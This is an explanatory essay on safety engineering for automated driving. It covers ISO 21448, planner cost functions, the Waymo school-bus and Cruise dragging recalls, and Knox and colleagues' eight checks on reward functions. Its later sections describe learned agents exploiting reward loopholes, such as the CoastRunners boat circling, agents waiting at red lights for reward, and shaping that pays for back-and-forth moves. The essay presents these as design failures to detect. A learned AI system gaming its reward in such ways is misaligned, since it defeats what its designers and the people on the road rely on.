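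Conrad and Schildbach report no simulation results, so their analysis doesn't measure how often these failures occur or how much the modifications help. They outline a study in which a detailed car model would drive through combinations of extreme conditions, such as the strongest permitted side wind on the steepest permitted bank. Testing every combination would take too long, so they propose testing pairs of extremes. They leave a large simulation study to future work and describe many of their triggering conditions as potential until someone runs it.

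*Proactive Emergency Collision Avoidance for Automated Driving in Highway Scenarios* (2023) describes a smaller check of this kind on another MPC planner. Its developers generated eight paths in one test and had a detailed simulated car follow selected manoeuvres. The car could follow them, with a slight mismatch along the direction of travel. Such a check can expose a poor vehicle model, but it can't show whether the planner chose the right path.

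### A method for insufficient specifications

Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) object in *Risk Management Core* that ISO 21448 gives general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for insufficiencies of specification. Conrad and Schildbach's results partly contradict this. Using ISO's list, they found that the planner could not make way for an ambulance or drive between lanes to avoid an obstacle, both of which are gaps in the specification. The list pointed them to the operational design domain but included no guidance on recognising a missing requirement there, so they relied on their knowledge of what happens on the Autobahn.

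The Risk Management Core is a general procedure for estimating risk, comparing it with an acceptance criterion and reducing it where necessary. To apply it to a specification, engineers first write the intended behaviour as facts and rules. Call the specified behaviour *T* and hazardous behaviour *H*. In the first round, engineers look for behaviour that is both specified and hazardous, *T* ∩ *H*. They change the rules, or restrict the operational design domain, until the risk is acceptable. In the second round, they look for hazardous departures from the specification, *H* \ *T*. The two risks together must satisfy

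$$r(T\cap H)+r(H\setminus T)<r_{\text{accepted}}$$

A wrong reward belongs in the first term.

In Salem and colleagues' example, an automated van approaches a zebra crossing near a T-junction. Its rules, based on the German traffic code, treat a pedestrian near the crossing as intending to use it and require the van to stop. These rules work for a pedestrian on the crossing. In a variation, the pedestrian steps into the road between the van and the crossing, too far from the crossing to count as near it. No rule requires the van to stop, so it continues at its target speed and hits the pedestrian.

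To estimate the risk, the engineers imagine 1,000 vans operating 22 hours a day in Berlin, or about 8 million hours a year. They assume three near misses per van per year and one death for every 3,000 near misses, which makes one death a year, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Their acceptance criterion is that the vans must be safer than human drivers. Berlin recorded one pedestrian death at such crossings from 2006 to 2011, and its traffic covers about 8.6 billion kilometres a year at an average of 24 km/h. (The paper prints 8.6 million, but its result requires billions.) Human drivers therefore cause about 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour, and the vans' estimated rate is roughly 270 times higher. The engineers must therefore change the specification to require the van to infer from the traffic situation whether a pedestrian intends to cross, and to stop if so.

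Salem and colleagues say they do not attempt a valid estimate of the risk, and the factor of 270 depends on the near misses they assumed. The comparison may also be uneven, because the Berlin figure covers deaths at crossings while the example involves a pedestrian some distance from one.

Salem and colleagues' method partly answers the objection. It examines insufficient specifications in a separate step, before sensor errors, and provides a criterion for deciding whether a gap matters. But somebody found this gap by thinking of a pedestrian who crosses in the wrong place. The method takes a catalogue of scenarios and a list of known sources of harm as inputs, and they treat the risk from gaps in these inputs as out of scope. An engineer who doesn't think of that pedestrian will complete the first round without finding the gap.

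### Searching for scenes where the cost fails

Some of this imagining can be automated. *SafePlanner* (2026) describes a program that generates driving scenarios from an operational design domain and looks for hazardous behaviour in the planner of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Some collisions are unavoidable, so a collision in such a search does not show that the planner is at fault.

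In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) tested an industrial planner that lists possible paths, scores each with a weighted cost and selects the one with the lowest cost. They call a collision avoidable if the same planner with different weights would not have crashed. They found more avoidable collisions by searching for a scenario and better weights together than by searching for a crash first and then for weights that would prevent it, because the search for a crash could return one that no weights would prevent.

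If different cost weights would have prevented a collision, that is good evidence that the planner's weights are wrong for that scenario. If no weights would have prevented it, the collision may have been unavoidable, or the cost function may lack a necessary term, which reweighting can't add. Calò, Liu and colleagues (2020) note in *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner* that new weights can also fail in other scenarios, so they also search for weights that prevent several collisions at once.

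*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program for finding reward flaws that may not end in a collision. It treats the designer's reward only as evidence of what the designer wants. The program keeps many candidate rewards that are consistent with the designer's choices so far, and picks the driving scene expected to narrow them down most. The designer watches the car in that scene and revises the reward. In a study with 14 robotics experts, rewards designed this way led to fewer violations in new scenes than rewards designed using random or crowded scenes. Some of the scenes exposed near misses that broke none of the seven rules the researchers used to count violations.

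The program can find a scene nobody had thought of, which the Risk Management Core cannot do, but it is limited to scenes its simulator can produce. A person must still recognise the behaviour as bad.

### Written costs and learned policies

These searches depend on testing each new cost function quickly. Comparing 100 candidate cost functions in 100 scenes requires 10,000 plans, which take five minutes at 30 milliseconds each. With reinforcement learning, each candidate reward would need its own trained policy. He and Dragan consider their method suitable for MPC but call the straightforward use of reinforcement learning within the method intractable.

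A written cost function is also easier to repair. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model reads a description of the scenario and the user's wishes, then sets each weight in an MPC planner's cost function to a whole number from 0 to 10 and must explain the change in everyday terms. The planner can use new weights at its next calculation, whereas a policy needs further training before a new reward affects its behaviour. Since ISO 21448 requires a new analysis after each modification, a planner whose weights change on the road would need evidence that the whole range of settings is safe.

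Tracing a failure is also simpler. Engineers can calculate the cost of their preferred path and compare it with that of the path the planner chose. If the preferred path satisfies the constraints but has a higher cost, the cost function is wrong. If it has a lower cost, the solver failed to find it. When a learned policy's bad behaviour gets a low score, there are more possible explanations. Training may have stopped too early or taught the policy a different goal, as with the camera that only watched the door.

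The short horizon and fixed predictions also limit what a planner can exploit. Conrad and Schildbach's planner treats the predicted movements of other cars as given, so it cannot learn that they will brake if it pushes in front of them. A reinforcement learning agent that practises in traffic can learn this by trial and error. Conrad and Schildbach want future planners to predict how other drivers respond, so that the car does not wait forever at a merge. If such a planner's cost function rewarded progress and ignored the inconvenience to others, its lowest-cost path could be to force its way in.

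## Robotaxi hazards with no broken part

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 robotaxis because they could drive past school buses that had stopped for children. No sensor, brake or computer had failed. Conrad and Schildbach analysed their planner on paper, but Waymo's cars were in daily service, so there is a record of what happened after engineers changed the design.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

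When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped until the signals end. Waymo's account of why its cars did not is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus, but if its software then calculated that it was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, the car would drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The feature existed before the problem, which began with a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. Waymo deployed the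 release widely in mid-September.

In ISO 21448 terms, the insufficiency of specification is the ranking of getting out of the way above staying stopped. The triggering condition is a stopped school bus positioned so that the software predicts the car is obstructing something. The prediction may also have been a performance insufficiency, since a bus does not need a clear path while it is loading children. The priorities resemble a cost function with bad weights, but it is unclear from the recall report whether engineers wrote them as rules or as costs, or whether they came from training.

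Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus with its stop arm out. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a company committee decided to issue a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Between 5 and 17 November Waymo updated every affected car so that avoiding obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped. The company decided on a formal recall only on 2 December. It linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

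The sequence of monitoring the cars, finding the insufficiency and modifying the function matches Clauses 13 and 8 of the standard quite well. But others were monitoring the cars too. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Media reports, not Waymo's monitoring, prompted the investigation that NHTSA opened on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

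Those reports concerned Atlanta, where a car drove around a bus while children were getting off. According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo said that the bus partly blocked a driveway and the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. That is a performance insufficiency triggered by the position of the bus. New priorities would not help a car that cannot see the signals. At least seven of Austin's 19 violations are not among the 12 citations that Waymo linked to its priority rule, so some of them may also have had other causes.

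### Violations after the update

On 20 November the Austin school district complained to Waymo about five violations since 5 November, when the company had assured the district by letter that updates were in place. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) describes one in which a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. These five violations are weak evidence that the update failed, because the cars involved may have been running the old software. Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, and the last of the 19 filmed violations came no later than 14 November.

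Later events are harder to explain in this way. Austin's school police chief said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* that on 1 December a Waymo car passed a school bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute. That month the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. By late January the district had counted 23 violations, Education Week (2026) reported.

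The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an event on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

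This sequence could have happened without the old priority rule. If the wrong answer was the triggering condition, the insufficiency is a design that allows one mistaken reply to make a correctly stopped car start moving again. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA found that most of the incidents reported to it occurred after 17 November 2025. The first 19 incidents in Austin all occurred earlier, so if NHTSA's total includes them, at least 20 occurred later. The update may still have corrected the priority rule, because the later incidents could have other causes. NHTSA intends to identify what caused them.

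Waymo told reporters that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but citations undercount events. The first event, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

The district and the company also disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo's safety chief, announcing the recall, cited 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. Austin's district wanted the cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until Waymo could guarantee that they would obey the law, but Waymo refused. A good overall record is not enough under ISO 21448, which also requires that no known scenario pose an unreasonable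 risk to specific road users, such as children getting off a bus.

The district was in effect asking for a smaller operational design domain, and Waymo has accepted such limits for other hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. NHTSA reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy. In July 2026 Waymo reported that its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists two possible causes: wrongly prioritising avoiding other hazards and failing to recognise the zone. The first looks like an insufficiency of specification, and the second is a performance insufficiency. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

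### A pull-over with a pedestrian under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her. She had been crossing against the signal when a human driver in the next lane struck her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the sequence from reports that Cruise commissioned.

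| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands in its lane, 21.5 feet ahead; braking now would avoid her |
| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
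| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

Cruise had designed the car to either stay where it was after a collision or pull over out of traffic, depending on what it had hit, where and how hard. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and therefore selected the pull-over response.

The wrong classification is a performance insufficiency. Its triggering condition was a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car, where the car's body partly hid her from its laser sensors. Her legs stayed visible to a side camera throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them after the impact. The insufficiency of specification is a rule that allowed the car to move a twentieth of a second after stopping, although it had just hit something it was treating as a possible person. Koopman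 argues that the car should have needed a remote operator's approval before moving again.

The engineering firm Exponent's technical analysis of the crash, published by Cruise (2024), found no hardware or software failure. The car's planner had checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would cross the car's own path, but not whether they would collide with each other. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on. The dragging is therefore much clearer evidence of an inadequate design than the first impact.

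Waymo and Cruise had both sensibly designed their cars to keep out of the way of traffic, but in both cases the car did this when it should have stood still. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis influenced Cruise's design. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he argues that waiting for remote confirmation would have avoided the dragging. Waymo's event of 12 January shows that the person who confirms can also be wrong.

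Field monitoring at Cruise depended on people passing on what they knew. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds and saw it pulling over, but the company's crisis team did not learn of the dragging until 3:45 the next morning. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA omitted the dragging. California suspended the company's permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The update would have kept the car still on 2 October. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025 (*Automated Driving System*, 2025). Cruise had ceased operations by then, so its remedy did not face a later inquiry like the one Waymo now faces.

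Cruise estimated from its driving data and simulations that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance is between 5% and 39%, so a road test of five million miles would probably not have revealed the problem.

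### Splitting the risk into stages

Engineers cannot wait for enough injuries to measure how often they happen. An annex to ISO 21448 suggests testing for the hazardous behaviour instead, because it is more common than the harm. Suppose the acceptance criterion allows one serious injury in 10 million hours. Suppose also that the behaviour exposes somebody to danger 1 time in 10, that the people involved fail to prevent harm in 1 in 5 of those cases, and that half of the resulting injuries are serious. One instance of the behaviour in 100 then ends in a serious injury, so the car may show the behaviour at most once in 100,000 hours.

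Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, find this too simple. The same harm can arise in several ways, and the annex does not add them up. Its later probabilities also leave out some of the earlier events on which they depend. Putze and colleagues propose this bound instead:

$$P(H)\le\sum_{T,B,E}P(T)\,P(B\mid T)\,P(E\mid B,T)\,P(H\mid E,B,T)$$

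*T* is a triggering condition, *B* a hazardous behaviour, *E* a hazardous event and *H* the harm. Each product is the probability of one route to the harm, and the sum covers all the known routes. The sum is an upper bound because it double-counts cases where routes occur together.

Invented figures for a robotaxi and a school bus show how this works.

| Stage | Signals visible | Signals hidden |
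|---|---|---|
| Car meets a stopped bus, *P*(*T*) | 1 in 100 hours | 1 in 2,000 hours |
| It drives past | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| A child is in its path | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| It hits the child | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Product | 2 per billion hours | 10 per billion hours |

The bound is 12 injuries per billion hours. Hidden signals are 20 times rarer than visible ones but contribute five times as much risk, so engineers who had not thought of them would have calculated a bound of 2.

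The stages also clarify the dispute in Austin. Waymo pointed out that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus, which concerns the last probability. Keeping the cars off the road at school hours would have reduced the first probability. The video of a student still in the road concerns the third. An average from ordinary traffic would be misleading for that probability, because a school bus flashes its lights when children are about to cross. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) likewise warns that triggering conditions and dangerous scenarios are generally not independent.

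All four probabilities depend on the car as well as its surroundings. Even how often it meets school buses depends on the route it chooses. Putze and colleagues therefore want separate evidence for each probability, or a reason why it isn't needed.

The bound assumes that harm arises only through routes that somebody has identified. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) describes a way to look for missing ones in perception. The researchers model the known triggering conditions as a network of probabilities and use a statistical test to look for signs of conditions missing from it. Experts examine the scenes in question and suggest new triggering conditions, which the researchers add to the model before testing it again. The method will still miss a condition that never appears in the recorded scenes.

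### Thirty million hours without an event

Long road trials can limit the total risk from unknown scenarios without identifying any of them. Suppose dangerous events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is

$$P(0\text{ events})=e^{-\lambda n}$$

If *n* hours pass without an event, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a quiet period would have had only a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

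$$\lambda_{95}=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Engineers need about 30 million hours without an event to support a limit of one event in 10 million hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving 10 hours a day would take 1,000 days. If one event occurs, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours.

A car that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If its true rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without an event. Even at a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. Testing for a more common hazardous behaviour takes far fewer hours. With the earlier figure of one serious injury in 100 instances, 300,000 hours without the behaviour would be enough, but the result would depend on that figure being right.

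The calculation also assumes exposure is stable. A fleet could drive millions of hours during the summer holidays and encounter few school buses. Austin's count of violations starts on 19 August because that was the first day of school.

The driving must be representative too. Austin's four-hour test with borrowed buses could not establish much, even if every car stopped every time. After 100 correct stops in a row, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 3%, and that figure applies only to buses, streets and traffic like those in the test. Hours in which the same cars repeat the same easy routes add little, because they are not independent samples of what the cars may meet. (Forecasts of rare outputs from language models face a similar sampling problem.)

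Someone must also notice violations before they can be reported. Austin had cameras on its buses, but a district without them might have reported none. The field reports that AI companies now publish about their agents may likewise omit events that nobody noticed.

The hardest condition to meet is that the system stays the same. Waymo's priority rule was present before August 2025, but a change to the prediction software, a separate component, made it dangerous. Hours driven with the earlier release would have been falsely reassuring. If we count only the roughly seven weeks between the wide deployment of the August release and the start of the repair, 3,000 cars at 10 hours a day would have driven about 1.5 million hours. Even with no events, that would support an upper limit no lower than one event per 500,000 hours.

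Further reinforcement learning changes the system and can also change how often it encounters triggering conditions. If training makes a policy enter a triggering condition more often, as it did with the CoastRunners boat, *P*(*T*) rises, and event-free hours from before that training no longer give an upper bound on the risk.

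## Reward functions for learned driving, and eight checks on them

Waymo and Cruise discovered the flaws in their designs after the cars entered service. A reward function is written before training starts, so engineers can examine it much earlier. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) propose eight checks and apply them to published rewards for self-driving cars. Four of the five researchers worked at Bosch, a large automotive supplier. The team gathered 19 papers, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examined ten of them closely, writing to the designers for details that the papers left out.

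### What the checks look for

| Check | Sign of trouble | What a reviewer needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving instead of an outcome | Written reward | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 studied closely had a safety guarantee |
| 2. Preference order | A trip that people think worse scores higher | Written reward | 7 of 9 failed |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Driving outscores standing still at an unacceptable crash rate | Written reward, human crash rates | 9 of 9 failed |
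| 4. Learnable loophole | An agent earns reward by behaving badly | Trained agent | One mild case |
| 5. Missing attribute | No term for an outcome that matters | Written reward, list of outcomes | 10 of 10 failed |
| 6. Redundant attribute | Two terms for the same outcome | Written reward | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the reward until the agent behaved | Design history | 8 of 8 |
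| 8. Incomplete description | No mention of the discount factor, step length or what ends a trip | Published paper | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues consider a reward flawed if it fails any of the first five checks, but treat failing any of the last three only as a warning. The totals vary because one of the ten tasks apparently allowed no collisions and the designers of only eight rewards described their design process.

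Only the loophole check needs a trained agent. When an agent behaves oddly, the reviewer calculates its score, then the score of the same trip with the odd behaviour removed. If the odd version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. A mild example was a car in a racing game that stayed in the middle of the track, where its reward was highest, and so missed the best racing line. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers had tuned their rewards to remove any worse loopholes before publishing.

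The result of the check for missing attributes depends on which attributes a reward function is expected to include. Knox and colleagues used eight: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passenger's experience and effects on the outside world. They call their judgement highly subjective. The preference and risk checks are more objective because they reduce to arithmetic.

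### Crashing, standing still and arriving

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. People would choose the parked car. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts up to 2 points each for overlapping the sidewalk and the opposite lane, depending on how much of the car is over the line. For collision damage it subtracts at most 0.00002 points, when the car is a total wreck.

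In its appendix, the preprint *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calculates scores for a 1 km trip. A car that drives 500 metres, reaches 60 km/h, swerves fully into the other lane and ends up a total wreck scores about 501, while a parked car scores 0. The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

The crash also ends the trip, so the car loses the points for the remaining 500 metres. A clean trip scores 1,003, which is more than a trip that ends in a crash, but crashing still scores more than staying at home.

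The risk check asks how often a car could crash before standing still became the better choice. Suppose a completed 10 km trip scores 100, a crash scores −500 and standing still scores 0. If a share *q* of trips ends in a crash, the average score is

$$100(1-q)-500q=100-600q$$

This falls to 0 when *q* is one sixth. Driving therefore scores higher than standing still as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. That threshold is about one crash per 60 km, or 55 km if a crashed trip counts as half a trip, as Knox and colleagues count it. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* uses scores a tenth as large. With those scores, a car that crashes on 10% of its trips still averages 4 points, which is more than it would get by standing still.

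Two of the nine rewards passed the preference check, so they have a break-even crash rate of this kind. One of them, for a car turning at an intersection, gives 1 point for getting across and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful turn scores 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting until time runs out −1. The break-even rate is about one crash in six turns, almost the same as in the invented example. A turn covers about 20 metres, so this is one crash every 0.11 km.

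The other reward was for driving through crowds, and its collision penalty increases with speed. A successful 40-metre trip scores about −31 and a crash about −2,342. (The preprint gives −515.71 for the crash, but its formula and final result require −2,342.) Standing still scores −120, because the reward subtracts a point every second. This time penalty offsets much of the collision penalty, so driving and standing still break even at one crash every 1.02 km.

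Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that, or roughly once every 2,000 km. They assumed that alcohol multiplies a teenager's crash risk by 37, which implies that sober drivers of that age crash about once every 75,000 km.

The comparison is rough because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police and cover all kinds of road, while the intersection reward covers one of the riskiest parts of a drive. If a driver made one such turn per kilometre, the break-even rate would be about one crash every 6 km, which is still more than 300 times the rate for drunk teenagers.

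A break-even rate also doesn't predict how often the trained car will crash. Crashing less still raises the score, so training may produce a car that crashes far less often than the break-even rate. The rate matters when someone uses the score to decide whether a car is good enough to drive at all. With the invented reward, a car that crashed every 70 km would score higher than a parked one.

### A penalty of five million

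Suppose the acceptance criterion is one crash in 50,000 trips, or 500,000 km. The 49,999 completed trips earn 4,999,900 points, so the crash penalty must be about 5 million points for the average reward to fall to zero at that crash rate.

A ratio of 50,000 to 1 between a crash and a trip is plausible when both are priced in money. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A death would then count 580,000 times as much as a trip worth $20. Most crashes kill nobody, so the ratio for the average crash should be lower.

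Designers avoid such penalties mainly because an agent crashes often early in training. With a penalty of 5 million, an agent that crashes on one trip in ten averages about −500,000. Even after a hundredfold improvement, to one crash in 1,000 trips, it averages about −4,900. Standing still always scores 0, so training can easily settle on a car that never moves. *DriveMind* (2025) reports similar behaviour in its comparison agents. Those whose rewards contained only penalties ended up almost stationary, and large safety penalties made another agent overly conservative.

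The training software can also shrink a large penalty. Some algorithms clip every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. Knox gives the example of a reward function with −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. After clipping to that range, the collision penalty is only as large as the reward for arriving. Discounting also weakens distant penalties. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, a penalty one minute away counts for about 0.2% of its value. The risk check uses the reward as written, so it does not account for either effect.

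Knox and colleagues propose two ways to avoid the frozen car. Developers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. In the example, the penalty might start at 500 and end at 5 million.

### Why points for partial progress mislead

An agent that rarely reaches its destination also gets little feedback about what it did right. Designers therefore often add reward shaping, meaning extra rewards for partial progress or for behaviour they expect to help.

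Knox's lecture illustrates the danger with a grid on which an agent must reach a goal square. Suppose the goal is five squares away and the agent gets 1 point for each move towards it. Walking straight there earns 5 points and ends the task. Stepping back and forth earns a point every two moves, so after 12 moves it has earned more than the direct route, and it can continue indefinitely. The CoastRunners boat circled for much the same reason.

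Subtracting a point for each move away removes the loophole, because a loop then earns nothing. This is a simple case of potential-based shaping, a method from 1999. The designer gives every state *s* a value Φ(*s*), such as minus the distance to the goal, and pays the agent for the change in it:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here *s*′ is the next state. With γ = 1, the extra rewards along any route add up to the final value minus the starting value, so detours can't increase the total. The best policy stays the same under the method's assumptions, but Knox warns that designers often overlook them.

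Designers in the driving papers shaped rewards less carefully. They gave points for staying near the centre of the lane or for overtaking, and subtracted points for changing lanes. A car that changed lanes to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room would lose points. Knox and colleagues closely studied eight shaped rewards and found that the designers had not separated the shaping from the true reward in any of them, so a reader could not tell which terms were only hints.

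Points for progress can mislead even when the designer wants progress. If a taxi earns points for the share of each route it covers, stopping halfway on every trip scores the same as completing half of its trips and cancelling the rest, though Knox and colleagues would much prefer the latter.

Designers usually discover such problems by training an agent, watching it and changing the reward. Knox reports that 92% of 24 surveyed experts had designed their latest reward this way. In a study where experts designed rewards for an agent that had to find food and water, 68% overfitted the reward to their training setup. One participant tried a reward that led to an average score of 138,092 with one learning algorithm, then settled on a different reward that led to 1,031 with the same algorithm. And 53% submitted rewards that failed when the food and water were 15 steps apart instead of 5.

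Designers who work by trial and error often skip the new analysis that ISO 21448 requires after each modification. A designer who changes a reward weight to stop one bad behaviour should at least recalculate the break-even crash rate.

### Reviewing a reward before testing

The checks fit into the sequence of ISO 21448. Clause 6 provides the acceptance criterion, which the risk check turns into a minimum crash penalty. The other checks belong mainly to Clause 7, the search for insufficiencies. For rewards, the eight checks partly supply the method that Salem and colleagues found missing from the standard. They also work on a planner's cost function. For example, the missing-attribute check would lead a reviewer of Conrad and Schildbach's planner to ask where its cost function accounts for the car behind.

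The checks are much weaker at finding triggering conditions. The risk check covers only trips that end in arrival, a crash or no movement, so a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone counts as arriving. A reviewer who lists "obeying the law" as an attribute may notice that the reward omits it, but must still think of school buses to find out whether the wording covers them.

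Reading the reward can also fail to reveal a problem when the designer is mistaken about the world. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's *Expectation Alignment* (2024), a supervisor wants an agent to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but confuses the two. The supervisor writes a reward that would work if their beliefs about the switches were correct, and the agent ends up in the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in such a case there may be no reward that both looks right to the supervisor and works. Because the mistake is in the supervisor's beliefs about the switches, they could review the formula carefully and still approve it, whereas testing would expose the mistake at once.

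*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no comprehensive way to validate a reward other than the eight checks. It argues that some of these checks are impractical to do by hand, since nobody can work through every situation in which a reward might encourage bad driving. It suggests starting from programs that generate critical scenarios automatically, which is similar to He and Dragan's search for revealing scenes.

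### Rewards in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning for driving has changed a good deal since Knox and colleagues' survey. Developers now use it to refine a policy that can already drive, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Such a policy doesn't need a small crash penalty to start moving, so designers have less reason to choose one.

Some systems still learn from scratch. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, wanted to replace shaped rewards with a simple one. They had found that agents trained with Roach, a popular shaped reward, sometimes waited at green lights. Roach pays a car for standing still at a red light, and lights in CARLA stay red for a long time, so an agent could earn more by waiting for the next red. Their own reward at each step is

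$$r_t=RC_t\prod_i p_{i,t}-T$$

*RC* is the percentage of the route completed in that step, and each *p* is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the points for offences such as speeding. A collision ends the trip and subtracts *T* = 1. The whole route is worth 100 points, so waiting or driving in circles can't earn more.

Removing the shaping worked once the agent had enough experience. With small training batches, the agent's driving score was 34 with the shaped reward and 21 with the simple one. With batches four times as large, it was 2 with the shaped reward and 38 with the simple one. After 300 million training samples, the agent trained on the simple reward scored 64. This is good evidence that designers can drop shaping, at least in simulation.

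The crash penalty is still low. A car that crashes halfway along a route collects 50 points and loses 1, while a parked car gets nothing. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty small so that early in training the agent does not lose points for starting to drive. They correctly point out that the best possible policy under their reward completes every route without an offence, but no real policy is perfect, and the preference check concerns how a reward ranks imperfect policies.

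*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) has a similar weakness. Its simulated cars get 1 point for reaching a goal and lose 0.75 for a collision, but they can continue after crashing, so a car that crashes once and then reaches its goal ends with 0.25 points.

Many newer systems use a benchmark score as the reward. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, gives each planned four-second path a score called PDMS. *FocusDrive* (2026) and *RAF-VLA* (2026) both train on it directly. *MTDrive* (2026) describes it as a set of penalties multiplied by a weighted average, and Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, give the weights:

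$$\text{PDMS}=100\times NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}$$

*NC* is 0 for a full at-fault collision and *DAC* is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. The other terms, each between 0 and 1, measure progress, the time margin before a possible collision, and comfort. A car that stays safely at rest can score about 58 and a crash scores 0, so PDMS passes the preference check.

| Reward | Crash | Standing still | Success |
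|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | 49 (crash halfway) | 0 | 100 |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* | 0.25 (crash, then goal) | 0 | 1 |
| PDMS | 0 | About 58 | 100 |

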